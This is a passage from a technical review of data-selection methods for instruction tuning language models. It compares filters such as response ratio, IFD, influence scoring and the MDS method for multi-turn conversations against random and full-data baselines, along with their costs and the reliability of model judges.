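A request to write a positive restaurant review, followed by the review, has a high response ratio, while the same review followed by the label "positive" has a low one. The team sorted the examples by each measure, split them into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on each part. The part with the highest response ratios gave the lowest perplexity on held-out examples.

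Similarity in meaning also seemed to work on one dataset, but much of its apparent effect came from its overlap with response ratio. Removing the examples with the highest ratios changed the pattern for similarity considerably, but removing the most similar examples hardly affected the results for response ratio.

The way the team divided the data probably explains much of this. Each part had the same total number of tokens, but the model learns mainly from the response tokens. In FLAN, one of the two datasets, the part with the highest ratios had a median of 44 prompt tokens and 24.5 response tokens. The rest had medians of 113.5 and 3. At those medians, responses make up 36% of the high-ratio part and less than 3% of the rest, so the high-ratio part gave the model far more response tokens to learn from.

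The judge's scores for the models' answers overlapped heavily, and each run used one random seed. Looking for a high response ratio is still sensible when training time is limited, but it would be a bad filter for a task with short answers, such as one-word labels, because it would remove the examples that teach the model to give them.

*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* measures usefulness more directly, by putting a candidate in the prompt as a worked example and checking how much this lowers the IFD of related examples. If a candidate lowers one related example's IFD from 0.8 to 0.6 and another's from 0.7 to 0.6, its average influence is 0.15. The full method gives more weight to related examples that are further from the candidate in meaning, then skips candidates too similar to those it has already kept.

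The hardest examples, as measured by IFD, were little more likely than others to be among the most influential. Of the top tenth by IFD, 10% on one dataset and 14% on another were also in the top tenth by influence, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Across all examples, harder ones were somewhat more influential on average, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.26.

Training on the 10% of a GPT-4-written version of Alpaca that the method selected beat training on all of it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a judge preferred the model trained on the subset more often than the one trained on the full dataset, by a margin of 21.5% of prompts. The advantage peaked with 15% of the data and then shrank. Selecting by IFD did almost as well, with a margin of 19.8%. The main experiments didn't test randomly chosen subsets, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the choice of examples and how much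 from training on fewer of them.

### Gains over random and gains over full data

The two comparisons are easy to separate if a study reports scores for the selected subset ($S$), a random subset of the same size ($R$) and the full dataset ($F$):

$$S - F = (S - R) + (R - F)$$

The first bracket is the gain from choosing well, and the second is the effect of using less data. If most of the pool is useful, the second is negative and the filter has to make up the loss. These are some of the results with all three scores, including a medical experiment in which the in-context influence method kept 30% of a question-and-answer dataset:

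| Filter and test | $R$ | $S$ | $F$ | $S - R$ | $S - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT grading, 7B model, knowledge | 36.9 | 38.8 | 40.9 | +1.9 | −2.1 |
| Length, Llama 3 on OpenHermes, average | 53.0 | 56.2 | 57.2 | +3.2 | −0.9 |
| RDS+ with 326,000 examples, average | 47.5 | 50.9 | 50.8 | +3.4 | +0.1 |
| Influence, medical exam questions | 29.5 | 46.0 | 44.2 | +16.5 | +1.8 |
| Influence, medical knowledge | 45.7 | 65.3 | 71.3 | +19.7 | −6.0 |

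The filter beats the random subset in every row but never beats the full data by as much as two points. In the last row, it scores almost 20 points above the random subset but six points below the full data. If a paper reported only $S$ and $R$, that filter would look very successful, but a developer who already had the whole dataset would get a lower score by using it.

In the 2023 results, filtering looks better in GPT-4's comparisons than on knowledge tests because the two measure different things. GPT-4 rated the responses of Chen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model above those of the model trained on all of Alpaca, but the filtered model scored lower on the knowledge test in the first row. Li and colleagues' model, trained on 5% of Alpaca, also did better in GPT-4's comparisons but scored 36.5 on MMLU, against 41.7 for the full-data model. Removing weak answers improves how a model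 responds, but it can also remove training examples that help with multiple-choice questions.

### When filtering is worth the trouble

A filter is most likely to beat the full dataset when much of the pool is harmful. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), a selection of 10,000 examples beat the full dataset by the widest margin on a noisy pool of worked reasoning. The gain was 4.89 points for Llama 3 8B and 3.29 for Qwen2.5 7B. Both models had already gone through post-training, and a large set of poor examples can undo some of that, so part of the gain may simply come from training on fewer of them.

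An unbalanced pool is a different problem, and fixing it may take less work. Taking equal numbers from each source, or one example from each group of similar ones, doesn't require anyone to judge which examples are good. It seems wise to try this first and to use a scoring method only if it beats the balanced subset.

Filtering also works better when the developer can specify the target task. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) used examples of the target task to choose about 8,000 training examples, which gave a lower test loss than randomly chosen ones. The gain was small when the pool and the target came from the same dataset, as one would expect, because a random sample of the pool already resembles the target.

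Selecting data with poorly chosen targets can give worse results than selecting at random. Ivison and colleagues tested this method with only difficult chat requests as targets. With the Tülu 2 pool, the average was 50.4, almost as good as with targets from the seven tests, and they concluded that high-quality targets generalise well to other tasks. With the Tülu 3 pool, the same targets gave an average of 67.3, more than seven points below random selection. The model had the best chat score in the comparison, 84.5, but its reading comprehension score fell from about 90 to 66. For a general assistant, the targets should probably cover every kind of task that matters.

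Then there is the cost of scoring. Diddee and Ippolito estimated what it would cost in 2024 to score all 52,000 Alpaca examples with each method:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT grading | $12.66 |
| DEITA | $33.80 |
| IFD | $111.15 |
| Training on all of Alpaca | $15.60 |

Two of the three methods cost more than training on everything. The cheapest doesn't save money either. If training costs are proportional to the number of examples, training on 10,000 adds $3.00, which brings the total to $15.66. But the scores can be reused, so a developer who trains many models on the same subset could still save money.

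With large pools, the calculation depends on the budget. By Ivison and colleagues' estimates, scoring an example with RDS+ takes a third as much computation as training on it for two epochs. For a pool of $P$ examples and a budget of $D$, the total cost is equivalent to training on

$$\frac{P}{3} + D$$

examples. This is less than the cost of training on the whole pool if $D$ is below two thirds of $P$. Choosing 326,000 examples from 5.8 million costs as much as training on about 2.3 million, or 39% of the full cost. But the same computation would also pay for training on 2.3 million random examples, and the team found that RDS+ became the better use of it only at budgets of roughly 326,000 or more. For a budget of 10,000, scoring would cost almost 200 times as much as training.

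Scoring the data with a smaller model takes less compute. When Ivison and colleagues averaged results over eight trained models, selections made by a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.9, compared with 63.0 for the best selector, which had 7 billion parameters. For a fixed format, the filter that needs the least compute, almost none, is a program that removes every example with the wrong layout. This removes the inconsistency that would otherwise limit the model's reliability.

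Whether filtering helps can also depend on the test. On LLMBar, which asks a model to recognise which of two responses follows an instruction, Diddee and Ippolito found that full data beat every subset, random or selected. With larger subsets, the selection methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do worse on IFEval. Learning to follow stated constraints, which IFEval tests, may require the variety of a large dataset. In Xia and colleagues' tests, Qwen2 scored 45.8 on IFEval after training on all of WildChat and no more than 42.5 with any subset of 10,000 examples. Llama 3 didn't show the same gap, scoring 47.9 with one selected subset and 46.4 with the full data.

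## Selecting whole conversations from noisy dialogue data

Most of the filters described so far score one question and one answer at a time, but a conversation can be a poor training example even if every answer in it is reasonable. *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a dataset in which ChatGPT wrote both sides of each conversation. A user's Google Play Store account has stopped working, and the assistant suggests clearing the app's cache and, if that fails, reinstalling the app. After two questions about the cache, the user asks what to do if clearing it doesn't work, and the assistant tells them to reinstall the app. That last exchange is fine on its own, but much of it repeats the first answer.

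### What turn-by-turn scores miss

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* describes several other faults in dialogue data. Later turns drift from what the user wanted, and many conversations end in a long exchange of pleasantries. Some answers have the wrong form, such as general advice when the user asked for steps.

Scoring each turn with a single-turn filter doesn't solve this. DEITA, the filter from Liu and colleagues, adds up the complexity scores of all the turns in a conversation. If every score is positive, a conversation ranks higher with a closing exchange such as "Thanks!" and "You're welcome!" than without it. Averaging the scores would fix that, but it still wouldn't detect repetition or drift.

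Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *ConsistentChat*, tested how much such faults matter. They took three sets of about 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT and trained a Llama 3.1 8B base model on each. Model judges then scored the results out of 10:

| Training conversations | Consistency | Multi-turn ability |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent | 6.70 | 8.03 |
| Random | 6.55 | 7.81 |
| Least consistent | 5.33 | 6.86 |

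Training on the least consistent conversations lowered the model's score by 1.22 points compared with training on random ones, while training on the most consistent raised it by only 0.15. A random sample of this pool evidently contained too few bad conversations to lower the score much.

### How MDS chooses conversations

*Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* presents MDS (Multi-turn Dialogue Selection), a method that scores whole conversations. MDS selected 10,000 conversations from a pool of 54,456 from Baize and another 10,000 from a pool of 66,948 from Banking, a customer-service collection. Baize's conversations are synthetic, and *Banking 300k Dataset Overview* lists Banking's as synthetic too, so the results may not carry over to chats with real users.

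MDS first groups the conversations by subject. A small model turns each user message into an embedding, a vector that is similar for messages with similar meanings. For a conversation $d$ with $T$ user messages, MDS averages their embeddings $q_t$:

$$v_d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

$v_d$ leaves out the assistant's answers because stock phrases in them could make unrelated conversations look alike. Since $v_d$ is an average, the same questions in reverse order would give the same vector, although the paper calls it a trajectory.

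A clustering algorithm, k-means, then divides the conversations into 1,000 bins, with an average of 54 Baize conversations in each. Within a bin, MDS picks conversations one at a time, each time taking the one with the highest value of

$$0.5\,s_i - 0.5\,r_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the conversation's cosine similarity to the centre of the bin, and $r_i$ is its similarity to the closest conversation already picked. A candidate with a similarity of 0.9 to the centre and 0.95 to the closest earlier pick has a value of −0.025. Another, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5, has a value of 0.10, so MDS picks it first. MDS keeps the first half of the conversations picked from each bin.

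Next, Qwen3 8B reads each question with its answer and rates how well the answer's form fits the request, from 0 for a clear mismatch to 2 for a clear match. MDS drops any conversation with an average rating below 1. This rule is lenient, since a conversation rated 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0 averages 1.2 and stays in. The rating prompt contains only one exchange, so the model can't tell when an answer ignores a format the user asked for in an earlier message.

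The last step compares turns with each other. Qwen3 8B lists the entities in each message, meaning the key things it mentions, and MDS scores each answer by

$$\text{ent}_t = \frac{|E_t^A \cap E_{\le t}^Q|}{|E_t^A|} + \frac{|E_t^A \setminus E_{<t}^A|}{|E_t^A|}$$

where $E_t^A$ is the set of entities in the answer, $E_{\le t}^Q$ is the set in the user's messages so far, and $E_{<t}^A$ is the set in earlier answers. The first fraction measures grounding, or how much of the answer concerns things the user has mentioned. The second measures novelty, or how much of it is absent from earlier answers.

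Suppose a bank customer wants to dispute a hotel's charge on their card, and the answer mentions four entities: the card, the hotel, a dispute form and a receipt. The customer has mentioned two of them, the card and the hotel. An earlier answer mentioned the card, so the other three are new. The score is

$$\frac{2}{4} + \frac{3}{4} = 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25$$

out of a possible 2. An answer without entities, such as "You're welcome!", scores zero. If three answers score 1.25 each and two exchanges of thanks follow, the conversation's average falls from 1.25 to 0.75. MDS therefore penalises the long goodbyes that DEITA's sum can reward.

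MDS ranks the remaining conversations in each bin by this average and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Each bin gets a share of the 10,000 places proportional to its original size, so common subjects get the most places but can't take all of them. The ranking doesn't check facts, so if the assistant invents a dispute form that the bank doesn't have, the form counts as a new entity and raises the conversation's novelty score.

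### Results on Baize and Banking

The team trained adapters for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, both already post-trained, and tested them on three sets of conversations. The first, MT-Eval, has 130 conversations that test general multi-turn ability. The second set is 1,000 conversations from ConsistentChat, the synthetic dataset that Chen and colleagues built. In the third, TopDial, the assistant has to steer the user towards a target, such as listening to a particular song.

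GPT-4o rated the responses from 0 to 10 for content, grammar, relevance and appropriateness. The table gives the average ratings after training on Baize. "Best rival" is the highest score in each row among six other selection methods, three of which are single-turn filters.

| Model and test | Original model | All data | Random 10,000 | Best rival | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MT-Eval | 8.04 | 8.09 | 8.00 | 8.08 | 8.16 |
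| Llama 3, ConsistentChat | 8.11 | 8.42 | 8.46 | 8.44 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3, TopDial | 7.12 | 6.61 | 6.58 | 6.98 | 7.12 |
| Qwen3, MT-Eval | 7.81 | 7.90 | 7.96 | 8.05 | 8.16 |
| Qwen3, ConsistentChat | 6.68 | 8.28 | 8.31 | 8.36 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3, TopDial | 7.71 | 7.14 | 7.15 | 7.22 | 7.32 |

Training on conversations chosen by MDS scored higher than training on the full pool, a random sample or the conversations chosen by any other selection method in all six rows. The random sample of 10,000 scored within 0.09 points of the full pool in every row, so the other 44,000 conversations added almost nothing. For Qwen3 on ConsistentChat, training on random conversations raised the score by 1.63 points, and choosing them with MDS added another 0.13.

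The paper summarizes its results as an average rank over 12 measures. MDS averaged 1.25 with both models, and no other method did better than 4.58. Ranks make a small lead look like a large one, because a method gets first place whether it wins by 0.01 or by a full point. MDS's lead over the best rival in the table is between 0.08 and 0.14. Each score is an average of five runs, but the results don't include the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell which of these leads are real.

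On Banking, more training data helped the model mention the right entities. The entity match score, which runs from 0 to 1, compares the entities in the model's answers with those in the reference answers. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the original model scored 0.184. Training on 10,000 random conversations raised the score to 0.313, and training on the full pool raised it to 0.354. MDS reached 0.351 with 15% of the pool. GPT-4o also rated the MDS model's answers slightly higher, at 6.72, compared with 6.58 for the full pool and 6.42 for random data.

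Entity match is a favorable measure for MDS because MDS ranks its training conversations by their entities. MDS has a smaller advantage on the judge's scores, which are less closely related to its selection method.

To find out which steps mattered, the team removed them one at a time for Llama 3. These judge's scores use a second set of criteria, including coherence and engagement:

| Selection from Baize | MT-Eval, judge | TopDial, judge | TopDial, entity match |
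|---|---|---|---|
| Full MDS | 7.52 | 6.48 | 0.173 |
| No form or entity scoring | 7.38 | 6.30 | 0.157 |
| Form and entity scoring only | 7.44 | 6.46 | 0.162 |
| No bins | 7.44 | 6.26 | 0.145 |
| No form filter | 7.42 | 6.46 | 0.148 |
| Random | 7.41 | 6.20 | 0.140 |

Every step seems to help, but selecting for variety alone did no better than random selection on MT-Eval. Scoring the conversations' content accounts for most of the gain on TopDial.

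MDS's advantage was larger late in a conversation. In the first three turns of MT-Eval, the selection methods gave similar results. After the tenth turn, the MDS model had an entity match of 0.554, compared with 0.538 for the best other method. Conversations in Baize average just under four turns, so by then the test conversations were much longer than most of the model's training examples.

### Reasons for caution

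On TopDial, a developer would have done at least as well by not training on Baize at all. Training on the full pool lowered Llama 3's score from 7.12 to 6.61, and MDS only brought it back to 7.12. On the second set of criteria, the MDS model scored 6.48, below the original's 6.68. Qwen3 did worse than its original version on both sets of criteria. MDS was still useful because it reduced the damage from training.

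The pool itself may explain the damage. In Baize, the assistant answers questions taken from Quora, which doesn't require steering anyone towards a song. Its answers are also short, because ChatGPT wrote each conversation all at once. When Xu and colleagues later had ChatGPT write the answers one at a time, the answers were about four times as long. Training a newer post-trained model on the original answers could easily make its answers less detailed.

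MDS's advantage may also depend on the number of bins. With 100, 500, 1,500 or 2,000 bins instead of 1,000, the Llama 3 model scored between 6.84 and 6.94 on TopDial, below the best rival's 6.98. On MT-Eval it scored between 8.04 and 8.10, about level with the best rival's 8.08. The TopDial score fell between 100 and 500 bins, jumped at 1,000, then fell again, which looks more like noise than a real optimum. If the team chose 1,000 after seeing these results, the main comparison is biased towards MDS.

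All of these quality scores come from model judges. Qwen3 32B agreed with GPT-4o on 92.1% of pairwise preferences, so the ranking is unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks. But the two judges could share a bias, which their agreement wouldn't reveal.

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on pairs of conversations, one of which had a deliberate flaw in a single turn. A judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 ranked second on conversations it had written, but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7. Weaker judges labelled many different flaws as evasion. GPT-4o wasn't among the 21, but the result is a reason not to rely too heavily on any one model's labels.

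The MDS team used GPT-4o's labels to check which faults their method removed. For each of four rival methods, they compared 1,000 conversations that only MDS had chosen with 1,000 that only the rival had chosen. GPT-4o found no notable error in 86% to 87.5% of the MDS conversations and 77% to 82.5% of the rivals'. Topic drift was less common in the MDS conversations in all four comparisons, by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Almost no answers in either group were in the wrong form, so the form filter may have had little to remove.

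Contradictions were less common in two comparisons and more common in the other two. The team suspects that MDS keeps longer and richer conversations, which give the assistant more chances to contradict itself. The entity score can't detect contradictions either. If the assistant promises a refund in five days and later says ten, both answers mention a refund, but the formula doesn't compare the two promises.

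Baize may also contain few exchanges that depend on earlier turns. The team swapped neighbouring exchanges in the 10,000 selected conversations and recalculated a score for how well each answer builds on earlier entities while adding new ones. The score fell only from 0.599 to 0.596 overall, and from 0.614 to 0.602 in the 20% of conversations that depended most on their history. Either the score is insensitive to order, or most of these conversations are close to a series of separate questions on one subject. If the second explanation is right, Baize may have few examples of a user correcting the assistant for any filter to find.

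### Generating consistent conversations instead

A developer can also generate new conversations from a plan, as Chen and colleagues did for ConsistentChat. They defined nine kinds of conversation, such as problem solving, teaching and shopping, and described how each usually proceeds. A technical support conversation, for example, moves from diagnosing the problem to improving the solution. Qwen2.5 72B wrote all the user's messages first. A model then wrote all the answers in one pass, with all the messages in the prompt, so an early answer could prepare for a later question.

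The team made about 15,000 conversations this way and trained three base models on them. They also trained the same models on about 15,000 conversations from each of four existing datasets. These are the multi-turn scores on MT-Eval:

| Training conversations | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 4.38 | 5.71 |
| LMSYS-Chat (real users) | 5.74 | 5.78 | 5.06 |
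| UltraChat (synthetic) | 6.65 | 6.85 | 6.23 |
| ShareGPT (real users) | 7.86 | 7.60 | 6.94 |
| ChatAlpaca (synthetic) | 8.12 | 7.73 | 6.68 |
| ConsistentChat | 8.38 | 7.93 | 7.14 |

Every model's score varied by more than two points depending on the dataset, even though the datasets had about the same number of conversations. ConsistentChat beat the best alternative by only 0.20 to 0.26 points. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, had also written ConsistentChat's user messages, so it may have favoured a familiar style. In separate tests of consistency, a judge from another model family, Llama 3.1 70B, ranked ConsistentChat first in five of six comparisons.

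The paper's abstract reports a 20–30% improvement in consistency, which roughly matches the gap between ConsistentChat and LMSYS-Chat, the weakest of the four datasets. The improvement over the best alternative for each model was 3–5%.

Like the stacked conversations that Graf and colleagues used for TurnWise, planned conversations can't include a user objecting to a bad answer. The prompt for ConsistentChat's answers also discourages follow-up questions. That keeps a conversation on course, but it could teach a model to guess a missing detail instead of asking for it.

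Filtering existing conversations may work about as well as generating new ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.03 on MT-Eval after training on the 10,000 most consistent ShareGPT conversations and 7.93 after training on the 15,000 generated conversations in ConsistentChat. On consistency, it scored 6.70 with the filtered data and 6.93 with the generated data. These scores come from separate experiments, in which random ShareGPT conversations gave 7.81 and 7.60 on MT-Eval, so differences this small don't show that either method is better.
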